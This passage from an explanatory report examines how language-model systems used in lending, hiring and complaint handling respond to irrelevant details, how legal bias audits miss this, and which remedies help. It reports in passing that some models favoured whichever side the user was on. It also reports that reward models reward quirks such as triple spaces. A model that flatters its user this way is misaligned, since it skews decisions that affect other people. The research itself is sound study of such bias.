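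This is a strong test of the later stages but not of the whole search. The 20 concepts came from an earlier run of the pipeline, so o3 had already generated them. The instructions also told the model to "always" approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, and a bias that strong is much easier to detect than a shift of three points.

Repeated runs give a better idea of what the pipeline misses. The researchers ran the loan task on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds. All five runs detected a gender bias, four detected the preferences for proficient English and formal tone, and only two detected a preference for ethnic minorities. No two runs found biases in opposite directions.

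If a single run has a 40% chance of finding a bias, three runs have a 78% chance of finding it at least once ($1 - 0.6^3$). Five runs are too few to estimate these chances precisely, but they are enough to show that finding nothing in one run is weak evidence of no bias. An auditor who repeats the search should count the tests from every run when correcting for multiple testing.

### What the search leaves out

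The pipeline cannot test a concept that o3 does not propose. It prompts o3 for high-level details that a biased human might use, which steers o3 toward familiar prejudices and makes it unlikely to suggest something like triple spaces. o3 also has little reason to propose a device if none of the thirty applications mentions one. Because the pipeline edits the applications one at a time, it cannot detect the effect of their order in a batch.

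There is some evidence that a good model can often guess the cause of a model's surprising behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines published cases in which researchers explained such behavior using a tool that reads a model's internal activity. Given only a description of the behavior, a version of Claude Opus named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But Claude was given a behavior that someone had already noticed, while o3 has to guess from the applications alone. The test also leaves out causes that nobody has found.

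The editing stage also leaves some possible influences untested. It removed 235 of 556 concepts (42%) because their edits changed something else as well. In hiring, it removed 167 of 257. All three ways of testing resume length failed because the shortened resumes lost achievements and job details. A test of school prestige failed because some edits replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a shorter degree from a community college. An age test failed because the older candidates also gained experience.

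These concepts remain untested, so an auditor should not take their absence from the results as evidence that they have no influence. Some are easy to test by editing the text by hand. For prestige, the auditor can keep the degree and change only the university.

The filter also lets some confounds through. A concept can pass with a quarter of its checked pairs rated unsatisfactory. A human who rated 75 pairs came within one point of the model's rating on only 80% of them, and even a one-point difference can decide whether a pair counts as acceptable. Before acting on a finding, an auditor should read a sample of the flipped pairs and repeat the test with edits from another model.

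### Other ways to search

Most other discovery methods of 2026 examine models that judge text rather than people. Wang and colleagues studied reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. They showed a language model several answers with their scores and asked it what the high-scoring ones had in common. They then tested its suggestions by editing answers, kept the best suggestions and asked for variations on them.

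They found the triple spaces this way. One sample answer happened to contain a typo, which led to the suggestion that spelling errors raised the reward model's score. Testing showed that spelling errors lowered it. Repeated words, the next variation, lowered it further, but extra spaces raised it, and the search then arrived at triple spaces. A method that tested only the first suggestion would have missed the triple spaces.

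Wang and colleagues had three models from different companies write the final edits, so the results were less likely to come from one model's way of editing. Ten of the 17 candidate biases replicated on new data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also combined suggestions with edits and found six candidate biases using 50 pairs of scored answers.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in judges, which are models that choose the better of two answers. The method starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer text, and a second model, the teacher, rewrites wrong answers to exploit them. When the judge picks a rewritten wrong answer, it has to explain its choice, and the teacher looks for new biases in the explanation. The paper reports 14 to 48 biases per judge, including preferences for novel information and for answers that exactly match a source.

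Lai and colleagues keep a candidate bias if the judge makes more errors after the edit, without testing for significance. A rewrite with no real effect would still raise the error rate by chance nearly half the time, so some of the reported biases are probably false. Others may be effects of answer length. For one judge, the edits raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it fell to 27.9% when the researchers cut the edited answers to their original length. Cutting may also have removed the text that carried the bias, so this result doesn't prove that length caused the errors.

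In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models' behavior, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, and then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with new queries. When the searching model relied on its own judgment, an estimated 40% to 95% of its discoveries were false. A statistical filter reduced that rate to about the 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

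Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss. It gives each candidate a score that starts at 1 and grows as evidence accumulates, like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the pattern is real. To accept $k$ of $K$ candidates with a false discovery rate of at most $\alpha$, each accepted candidate needs a score of about

$$\frac{K}{k\alpha}$$

With 50 candidates, five acceptances and a 10% limit, the required threshold is 100. A method that had to allow for 200 candidates in advance would require 400, even if it tested only 50. DISCO can use the number it tested. None of these experiments involved decisions about people, but the same problem arises whenever a model proposes many possible influences.

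The last approach needs neither suggestions nor edits. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had three models choose the better answer in each of 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learned 32 features describing how the answers in a pair differ. A language model then named the features, and 18 of the names passed a check on other pairs. In a separate dataset of academic advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal comments, while people preferred shorter and less formal ones.

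This method can find a pattern that no model would have proposed, but only if the existing texts differ in that respect. It finds only correlations, so GPT-5.1 may have preferred the longer comments because they contained better advice, not because they were longer. Much of what predicts the choices also lacks a verified description. These features scored 0.61 to 0.66 at predicting the three models' choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features trained directly on the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had a description that passed the check.

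| Method | Source of the suspects | Test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Thirty applications | Paired edits with a strict correction | Unfamiliar quirks and admitted influences |
| Wang and colleagues | Answers and their scores | Paired edits by three models, then new data | Traits that a second model does not dislike |
| Lai and colleagues | The judge's explanations of its errors | Any rise in the error rate | Decisions with no known right answer |
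| Wedgwood and colleagues | Differences between judged texts | Correlation | Whether the feature causes the choice |

A lender could combine these methods. It could show the proposing model past applications with the system's decisions, as Wang and colleagues do with scores, and add suggestions from loan officers and a search for correlations. It could then run paired tests, with a paraphrase baseline, on applications not used in the search. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that, for 1,000 applications and 100 concepts, their pipeline costs $80 to $200 to prepare and $10 to $350 to run on each model.

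## Judging what an audit of protected attributes misses

Many organizations will probably run only the tests that the law requires, which usually cover a short list of protected attributes. Whether these audits miss most of the problem depends on what they measure and what counts as the problem.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is the best-known requirement of this kind. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment by scoring, classifying or recommending candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. CIO Dive reported that the city would begin enforcement on July 5, 2023.

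Under the rules the city adopted that year, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The *impact ratio*, also called the adverse impact ratio, divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

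If a tool selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 150 of 500 women (30%), the ratio for women is $0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75$. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Auditors usually compare the result with the four-fifths rule, a 1978 federal guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring method disadvantages a group.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the researchers also require the gap to be statistically significant. They use the statistic

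$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of both groups together. A value of at least 1.96 is significant. The example gives $z = 3.3$. If the tool had selected 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.75 but $z$ would be only 0.66.

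The required audit doesn't cover every protected attribute. The 2023 rules ask for no ratios by age, disability, religion or national origin.

The law was still in force in September 2026, when the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) described it as the first of its kind in the country. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as a reason for its limited effect.

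That may be changing. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, the law firm WilmerHale tells clients to expect the city agency responsible for the law to enforce it more aggressively. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Anyone planning an audit should check whether the city has amended its 2023 rules.

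The federal position is less settled. Under disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. A 2025 executive order put this theory under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment law was still unclear.

### How an unstable system passes

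An impact ratio uses one decision per applicant, so it cannot show what would have happened if the applicant had written differently. Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 500 women, and an auditor then has every application reworded without changing any facts. These are invented results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected with the original wording | 200 | 190 |
| Selected originally, rejected after rewording | 50 | 50 |
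| Rejected originally, selected after rewording | 50 | 50 |
| Selected after rewording | 200 | 190 |

The impact ratio for women is 0.95 with either wording, so the tool comfortably passes the audit. But changing the wording changed 200 of the 1,000 decisions, a flip rate of 20%. Of the 390 people originally selected, 100 would not have been selected if they had worded the same facts differently.

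An incidental attribute can affect the ratio if it is more common in one group. Suppose a tool selects 40% of formal writers and 20% of informal writers, whatever their race. If 30% of applicants from one racial group and 60% from another write informally, the selection rates are 34% and 28%. The ratio is 0.82, so the tool still passes, although writing informally halves an applicant's chances.

A paired test that swapped only the names on these applications would find nothing, because the tool ignores names. The impact ratio at least shows a gap that someone could investigate. The two kinds of audit can miss different problems, so an employer that has done one cannot assume that the other would give the same result.

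### Three meanings of "most of the problem"

The claim that these audits miss most of the problem could mean that a model responds to many incidental attributes and only a few protected ones. It could also mean that incidental attributes shift approval rates more, on average, than race or sex does. Or it could mean that incidental attributes change the outcome for more people, including when some people's gains offset others' losses in the average.

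A model might respond to twenty incidental attributes that each flip one decision in a thousand, and to one protected attribute that flips fifty in a thousand.

### Counting the influential details

The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues is useful here because it was not limited to protected attributes. In their prompt, they asked for factors that should not matter and gave both protected attributes and incidental metadata as examples. They reported 52 unverbalized biases across seven models and three tasks.

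Most of the findings concern protected attributes. For the six models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers count 22 findings for gender and 21 for race or ethnicity, though one of those 21 is really about religion. Grok adds two for race and one for gender. Only six findings concern language or tone: one for Spanish fluency, three for English proficiency and two for formal tone.

This total counts some biases several times. The pipeline tested pronouns, first names and other signals of gender separately, so Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring appears four times. Other ways of counting the same results give a different picture:

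| Unit counted | Protected attributes | Language and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Every reported finding | 46 | 6 |
| Each attribute once per model and task | 25 | 6 |
| Each attribute once | 3 | 3 |

The last count includes three protected attributes (gender, race or ethnicity, and religion) and three other details (Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal tone). The number of influential details depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides them, so it is a poor measure of how much an audit misses.

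The pipeline's filter also affects the count by discarding any influence that the model cites too often in its reasoning. In hiring, it removed an 18-point preference for applicants who expressed a willingness to learn, an 11.5-point preference for international experience, and the larger effect of flawless English. Across the six models, the pipeline dropped 83% of the unreported combinations of concept and model because the model cited the concept, and 17% for lack of a significant effect. Many of the cited concepts were legitimate criteria, and the pipeline dropped some before measuring their effects. The tables therefore can't show how many incidental attributes influence these models.

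The filter removed protected attributes too. In university admissions, the first check of the models' reasoning eliminated about 80% of the concepts, partly because the models openly discussed demographics. It is hard to say whether the filter lowered the count of protected attributes or the count of other details more.

An auditor with time for only a few tests is still more likely to find something by starting with gender and race, which had effects in all three tasks. The language effects were less consistent. Formal tone lowered the interview rate in the hiring task by 1.3 points, which was not significant, and Spanish fluency had almost no effect on loan decisions.

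### Language as a proxy for origin

The count also depends on whether language is treated as an incidental attribute. Favoring flawless English may reward care and clarity, or it may disadvantage people who grew up speaking another language. Spanish fluency may signal ethnicity as well as skill. If flawless English and Spanish fluency both count as proxies for origin, 50 of the 52 findings concern protected attributes and the other two concern formal tone.

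A required audit might not find the other 50. New York's rules group applicants by race and ethnicity, not by native language. If a tool rejected Polish applicants for small grammatical errors, the selection rate for white applicants would fall only slightly, because that category also includes many native English speakers. An audit that grouped applicants by national origin or first language could detect the effect.

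### The size of the average shift

Arcuschin and colleagues report shifts of about the same size for both kinds of attribute. In their main tables, the average is 3.4 percentage points for gender, race and religion and 3.7 for language and tone. The second group has only six findings, so the difference means little. Both averages leave out effects that were too small to detect or that the models cited.

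Incidental attributes sometimes cause larger average shifts than protected ones, but there is no general pattern. In Rozado's experiment, being listed first helped a candidate slightly more than being a woman did. In Priest's audit of complaints, the gaps between writing styles were below one point.

Every gender finding in the six models favored women, and every finding for race, ethnicity or religion favored the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected an earlier bias, but they have no direct evidence for this. An audit should therefore check for shifts in both directions. The impact ratio covers both because it compares each group with the one the tool selects most.

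The four-fifths rule would still miss most shifts of this size. If a model favors women by 3.4 points, the ratio falls below 0.8 only when the selection rate for women is below 17%. For a shift of six points, the largest in the tables, that threshold is 30%. At a selection rate of 50%, a six-point shift gives a ratio of 0.88, so a tool with a proven bias on a protected attribute can pass an audit of that attribute.

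### People whose outcome changes

Basu and Chakraborty make the most direct case that audits focus on the wrong attributes. Their benchmark, ICE-Guard, contains 3,000 invented cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and healthcare. Each case has two versions that differ in one of three ways: the person's name or demographic group, the prestige of a source or credential, or the framing of a fact ("95% of patients survived" becomes "5% of patients died").

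Across 11 models, changing the prestige flipped 5.8% of decisions, changing the framing flipped 5.0%, and changing the demographics flipped only 2.2%. Prestige flipped more decisions than demographics in 10 of the 11 models. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, where demographics flipped 2% and prestige and framing flipped 1% each, although the paper states that demographics were never any model's worst category.

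These averages depend on very few cases. Each model judged ten cases for each combination of field and type of change, so one flip moves that model's rate by ten percentage points. The researchers pooled the eleven models' answers to get about 110 per combination, but if all the models judged the same ten cases, two or three oddly written ones could produce a pooled rate above 20%.

Finance accounts for much of the difference. Its flip rates were 22.6% for prestige and 20.4% for framing, while the other nine fields averaged about 3.9% and 3.3%. The finance decisions are also about whether to buy an investment, not about a person. Prestige still had a sizable effect in hiring, where it flipped 10.9% of decisions.

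The study's noise baseline of about 5% is also a problem. The averages for prestige and framing are close to it, and the nine-field averages are below it. The demographic rate is less than half the baseline, which would be odd if the baseline measured ordinary instability in the same cases. The baseline came from 300 separate pairs, and a 5% rate in a sample that size is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 8%.

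Basu and Chakraborty tried to separate real effects from noise by comparing the models' explanations for the two decisions. They used another model to check whether the explanations implied each other. In 80% of the 140 flips the explanations did not, and they classified those flips as "reasoned". This check is weak because a model that reaches opposite decisions by chance will usually write different explanations for them too.

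The edits also differ in size. Swapping a name changes a word or two, while reframing a fact can change a whole sentence. Yang and colleagues showed that larger rewordings flip more decisions, so part of the gap between the effects of framing and names may come from the amount of text changed.

Prestige may also be evidence. In one finance case, the same figures come with a recommendation from either JP Morgan's top analyst or a retail investor's blog. A reader could reasonably give the analyst's opinion more weight, though not much more if the figures already support a decision. A decision that changes with the framing is harder to defend, because the two survival statistics mean the same thing.

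ICE-Guard is therefore better evidence that recent models rarely change a decision when only a name changes than it is for the ranking of the three influences.

### Evaluating call-center workers

A larger study found less difference between protected and incidental attributes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), by researchers at the software company Observe.AI, tested 18 models' evaluations of workers based on 3,000 real customer calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker greeted the customer. Evaluations like these can affect pay and promotion.

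The researchers varied 13 details. Four concerned the worker's identity: gender, ethnicity, religion and disability. Five concerned context, such as past scores, job title and the time of the call. The other four concerned style: directness, politeness, formality and how strongly the worker expressed sympathy. Another model checked that each edited transcript kept its meaning.

A model's average flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. The table shows averages across the models for five of the edits:

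| Detail changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Ethnicity, through the name alone | 6.0% |
| Ethnicity, through the name and language | 9.7% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Strength of sympathy | 7.9% |

Changing gender flipped nearly the same share of answers as changing formality. Changing ethnicity had a larger effect when the edit also added cues such as a few words of Spanish, but that edit changed more of the text. The results also include a "robustness" rate of 3.8%, which probably reflects the models' ordinary instability. If so, changing gender or formality adds only about three percentage points to that rate.

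The largest flip rates, up to 16.4%, came from telling the model about the worker's past performance. An audit of only protected attributes would miss this effect, because past performance is not one of them. Past scores might be reasonable evidence if the transcript were unclear, but here the model could read what the worker said, so the scores were irrelevant to whether the worker greeted the customer on that call.

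Some of the style changes could also be relevant. One question was whether the worker acknowledged the customer's concern, and "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that" does so more clearly than "I see." Mayilvaghanan and colleagues treat any flip from such a change as a fault.

### Flip rates behind the average shifts

The results of Arcuschin and colleagues allow another comparison. They report net shifts, but the flip rate can be estimated from the net shift $d$, the number of pairs $N$ and the value of $z$ that corresponds to the p-value in McNemar's test:

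$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{d^2 N}{z^2}$$

For formal tone in Gemma 3 27B's loan decisions, $d = 0.044$, $N = 1{,}490$ and $z = 5.77$, which gives about 9%. The next table applies the formula to six findings for which the paper gives all three numbers:

| Attribute | Model and task | Net shift, points | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 16% |
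| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 14% |
| Ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 10% |
| English proficiency | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 10% |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 9% |
| Spanish fluency | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 8% |

In these examples, changing a protected attribute altered at least as many decisions as changing the language or tone. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ and the flip rates include chance changes. Still, the rates are not evidence that incidental attributes affect more people than protected ones do.

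The claim is more convincing when the problem includes any change of wording rather than one particular detail. In Priest's audit, many awards depended on how the complaint was written, and for Jev the exact wording mattered far more than the persona. A demographic audit would miss nearly all of that instability, and so would an audit that only added tone or grammar to the list of groups to compare. To detect it, an auditor has to reword each case and count how often the decision changes.

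### Racial disparities that an overall audit missed

Audits can also miss disparities in the attributes they are designed to check. Bommasani and colleagues studied hiring software from pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. The software uses conventional machine-learning models, not language models. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

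Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants, the lowest of any group, is $52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90$, so the software passes the four-fifths rule.

The researchers then calculated the ratios separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have passed the screening.

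Pooling hides such gaps because disparities in different jobs can cancel. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, this could look as follows:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio of the lower rate to the higher |
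|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.73 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.95 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is statistically significant ($z = 2.1$). The pooled ratio shows almost no difference.

This matters for Local Law 144 because a vendor can give an auditor combined data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not distinguish pooled ratios from ratios for each position, and that its worked example appears to merge the data. They recommend measuring each position separately, as federal guidelines do.

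The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The games contain no names or other obvious demographic details. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), one of the researchers, Sarah Bana, guessed that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race, but said the study had no causal evidence. If she is right, an incidental attribute caused a disparity that an audit by race could detect, provided the results were analyzed separately for each job.

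About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers expect their figures to understate the disparities. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not by itself show that an employer broke the law.

Even an audit of each position would miss people whom the software rejects repeatedly. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. This gives some support to Creel and Hellman's premise that shared systems reject the same people, though Creel also co-wrote the study.

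Part of the pattern may reflect weaker applicants. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent fictitious resumes to 108 large American companies, in which they found no excess of repeated rejections. But the resumes in that experiment were about equally appealing, so it could not show how often real differences in ability lead to repeated rejection. An auditor would need to follow individual applicants from one employer to the next to find out, and no impact ratio does this.

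## Reducing the influence and checking the remedy

If a system responds to an irrelevant detail, its operator can try several remedies, from deleting a field to editing the model itself. Some remedies reduce profiling and others reduce arbitrariness, so a remedy can close the gap between groups while leaving individual decisions as unstable as before.

### Removing fields

If the lender's software deletes the phone type, the email address and the "Sent from my iPhone" line before it builds the prompt, those details cannot affect the model's decision. This costs almost nothing. The operator should store the deleted fields separately, because an auditor will need some of them to compare groups. American mortgage lenders already record race for later analysis without using it in the decision.

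The main weakness of removing a detail is that proxies for it remain. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, made versions of 1,000 real mortgage applications that differed only in the stated race and the credit score. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. When the researchers replaced the stated race with names that most people associate with one racial group, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for interest rates. When the applications gave neither race nor names, applicants from the city with the largest Black population in their state still got rates 0.06 points higher than those from the city with the smallest.

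Deletion also can't remove tone or grammar, which are part of the sentences that state the facts.

### Telling the model to ignore a detail

Adding an instruction to the prompt is just as easy, and it sometimes works. When Bowen and colleagues put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws did less, reducing the two gaps by about 70% and 30%. As a small side effect, the first instruction weakened the credit score's legitimate influence on white applicants' interest rates by about 8%.

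Such an instruction may stop working when the rest of the prompt changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks found that four anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated race and gender gaps in simple hiring prompts. When they kept the instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in interview rates. Having the models reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

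An instruction can also reduce the average gap while making individual answers worse. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people. They wrote each one in eight versions, covering four races and two genders, and in a blinded version that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the log-odds of "yes" were, on average, from the model's own answer to the blinded version:

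| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average gaps between groups, but every one of them moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Some of the added distance is a shift toward "yes" that affects all groups alike. But in a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 had favored men, and asking it to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender made it favor women by a wider margin.

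The last row shows that redacting the text is not enough if the original is still in the conversation. The reliable method is to send the redacted text in a fresh request. When Christian and Mazor gave the models the answer from such a request, both mostly adopted it, and no significant gap remained for any group. The models were less reliable at redacting the text themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, they made a fresh request in only 24% to 30% of cases, and most of Qwen's requests still contained gendered pronouns. An operator should therefore use its own software to redact the text and check the result. This takes extra computation and time.

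The same paper also tested the effect of which side of a dispute the user is on, a detail that is not a protected attribute. Instructions had little effect on Qwen, which strongly favored the user. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's preference for the user without removing it, and "Do not be sycophantic" turned it into a bias against the user. Replacing "my side" and "their side" with arbitrary letters in a fresh request hid the detail completely. But when the models saw the blinded answer and could overrule it, they followed it more often if it favored the user, so it is safer to use the blinded answer directly.

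### Averaging over orders or wordings

Averaging works well for file order because the operator can produce every relevant order exactly. Suppose a model compares candidates A and B. Let $m$ be its preference for A in log-odds and $b$ the advantage of being listed first. Then

$$\frac{(m + b) + (m - b)}{2} = m$$

The advantage cancels if it is the same size for both candidates. If the model returns only a choice, the operator can accept it when the model picks the same candidate in both orders and send the other pairs to a human reviewer. In the invented test of 100 resume pairs, 40 would go to a reviewer.

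Showing two candidates in both orders takes two requests. Roy and colleagues ran all 24 orders of four resumes, but a Latin square puts each resume in each position once with only four orders. For longer lists, Du and Liu describe a common approach of repeating the request with the candidates in random orders and combining the rankings. Scoring each application separately avoids order effects, but the model then cannot compare candidates directly.

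Averaging over wordings is meant to reduce arbitrariness. It does little about profiling if every wording keeps the applicant's informal tone, because the average then includes the same penalty. Averaging also helps only if it covers the main source of instability. Priest averaged Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the possible outcomes and kept the share of monetary awards constant. The chance that two versions of a complaint written in different styles received different decisions about money fell only from 3.3% to 3.2%, because most of the instability came from the complaint's wording, not the order of the outcomes.

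### Rewriting every case into one style

If the tone of a letter affects the decision, the operator can first have a model rewrite every letter in the same tone. Priest tested this on 500 of the held-out complaints, each in its 36 persona styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 texts in a plain, neutral, polite and chronological style, with instructions to change nothing else. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then judged the rewritten texts. In a second test, each text was rewritten in three styles (plain, formal and simple), and Priest averaged the three outcomes.

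The table gives the gaps between groups, measured in steps on the three-outcome scale. A positive gap favors older, college-educated or higher-status styles. "Instability" is the average difference in outcome between two versions of the same complaint.

| Measure | As written | One style | Three styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, education gap | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o-mini, status gap | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
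| Jev, education gap | 0.008 | −0.007 | about 0 |
| Jev, age gap | 0.015 | −0.012 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instability | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.120 |
| Jev, instability | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.068 |

Using one standard style reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The gaps in the rate of monetary remedies actually awarded shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. The intervals for the remaining gaps include zero. Priest repeated the comparison with fresh decisions on 100 complaints, but the result was too imprecise to confirm the reduction.

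The rewriting did not make the systems less responsive to facts. Priest measured this with the positive controls, which strengthen or weaken the customer's case:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{difference between strong and weak cases after rewriting}}{\text{difference between them before}}$$

Retention was 99% for GPT-4o-mini and 102% for Jev with one style, and 96% for both with three.

For Jev, however, the single style reversed the education and age gaps, which were almost as large as before but favored the other group. The reversal appeared again in the fresh decisions. One possible reason is that the rewriting did not fully remove the personas' vocabulary. The persona explained 72% of the variation in vocabulary before the rewriting and 32% afterward. An operator who tested the remedy only on GPT-4o-mini would have missed the reversal.

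Rewriting complaints in a single style also did not make individual decisions detectably more stable. Two differently worded complaints become two different plain texts, and the system still responds to the differences between them. Averaging over three styles reduced instability by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev, but part of that reduction would occur with any three decisions, because an average varies less than a single result. Combining the three styles by majority vote hardly affected who got money. The chance that two versions of a complaint received different monetary decisions fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev.

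Each rewrite costs about as much as the decision, so three styles triple the cost of the process. Rewriting can also damage a case. In 6.5% of the standardized texts, at least one of two checking models found a change that could affect the remedy, though only 0.2% of the texts were flagged by both. The standard style also made the complaints less emotional, which could hide a customer's distress. Priest recommends using the rewritten text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

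### Extracting facts and applying fixed rules

A stricter approach is to stop the model from making the decision. Basu and Chakraborty had models fill in a short form about each case, then had an ordinary program apply fixed rules to the form. In their lending example, the model labels the applicant's credit as good, fair or poor, employment as stable or unstable, and debt relative to income as low, medium or high. Good credit earns two points, and stable employment and low debt earn one point each. The program approves the loan if the total is at least two.

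The form also has a field for the loan's purpose, which earns no points. In the vacation loan example, the vacation and the applicant's tone could affect the decision only by changing one of the three labels. The method can therefore reduce both profiling and arbitrariness, provided the labels are stable.

The researchers compared flip rates for nine models, pooling the changes of demographics, prestige and framing:

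| Model | Model decides | Model extracts, rules decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The median reduction in flip rate was 49%, but GPT-5.2's rate rose by about two-thirds, from about 11 flips in 300 pairs to about 93 in 1,500. Basu and Chakraborty think the likely cause is that GPT-5.2 extracted facts inconsistently. The increase is not firmly established, because treating the two sets of pairs as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.09.

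Poor extraction could make matters worse. An applicant might have stable employment, medium debt and a credit history between good and fair. The label "good" gives three points and an approval, while "fair" gives one point and a rejection. A model that decides without a fixed rule can weigh the borderline history against everything else in the file, so a small change in how it rates the credit history may not matter. Under the fixed rule, the same small change can move the score by two points and reverse the decision.

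The results for different fields fit this explanation. In hiring, the flip rate for prestige fell from 10.9% when the models decided freely to zero, and in finance it fell from 22.6% to 10.3%. In education it rose from 0.9% to 12.2%, and the rate for framing rose from zero to 16.3%. Basu and Chakraborty present the education figures as leftover bias, even though both rates rose. The two sets of figures cover different numbers of models and cases, but that is unlikely to explain such large increases. The education form includes "program fit," which is more a judgment than a fact, so the model may still be making the unstable part of the decision.

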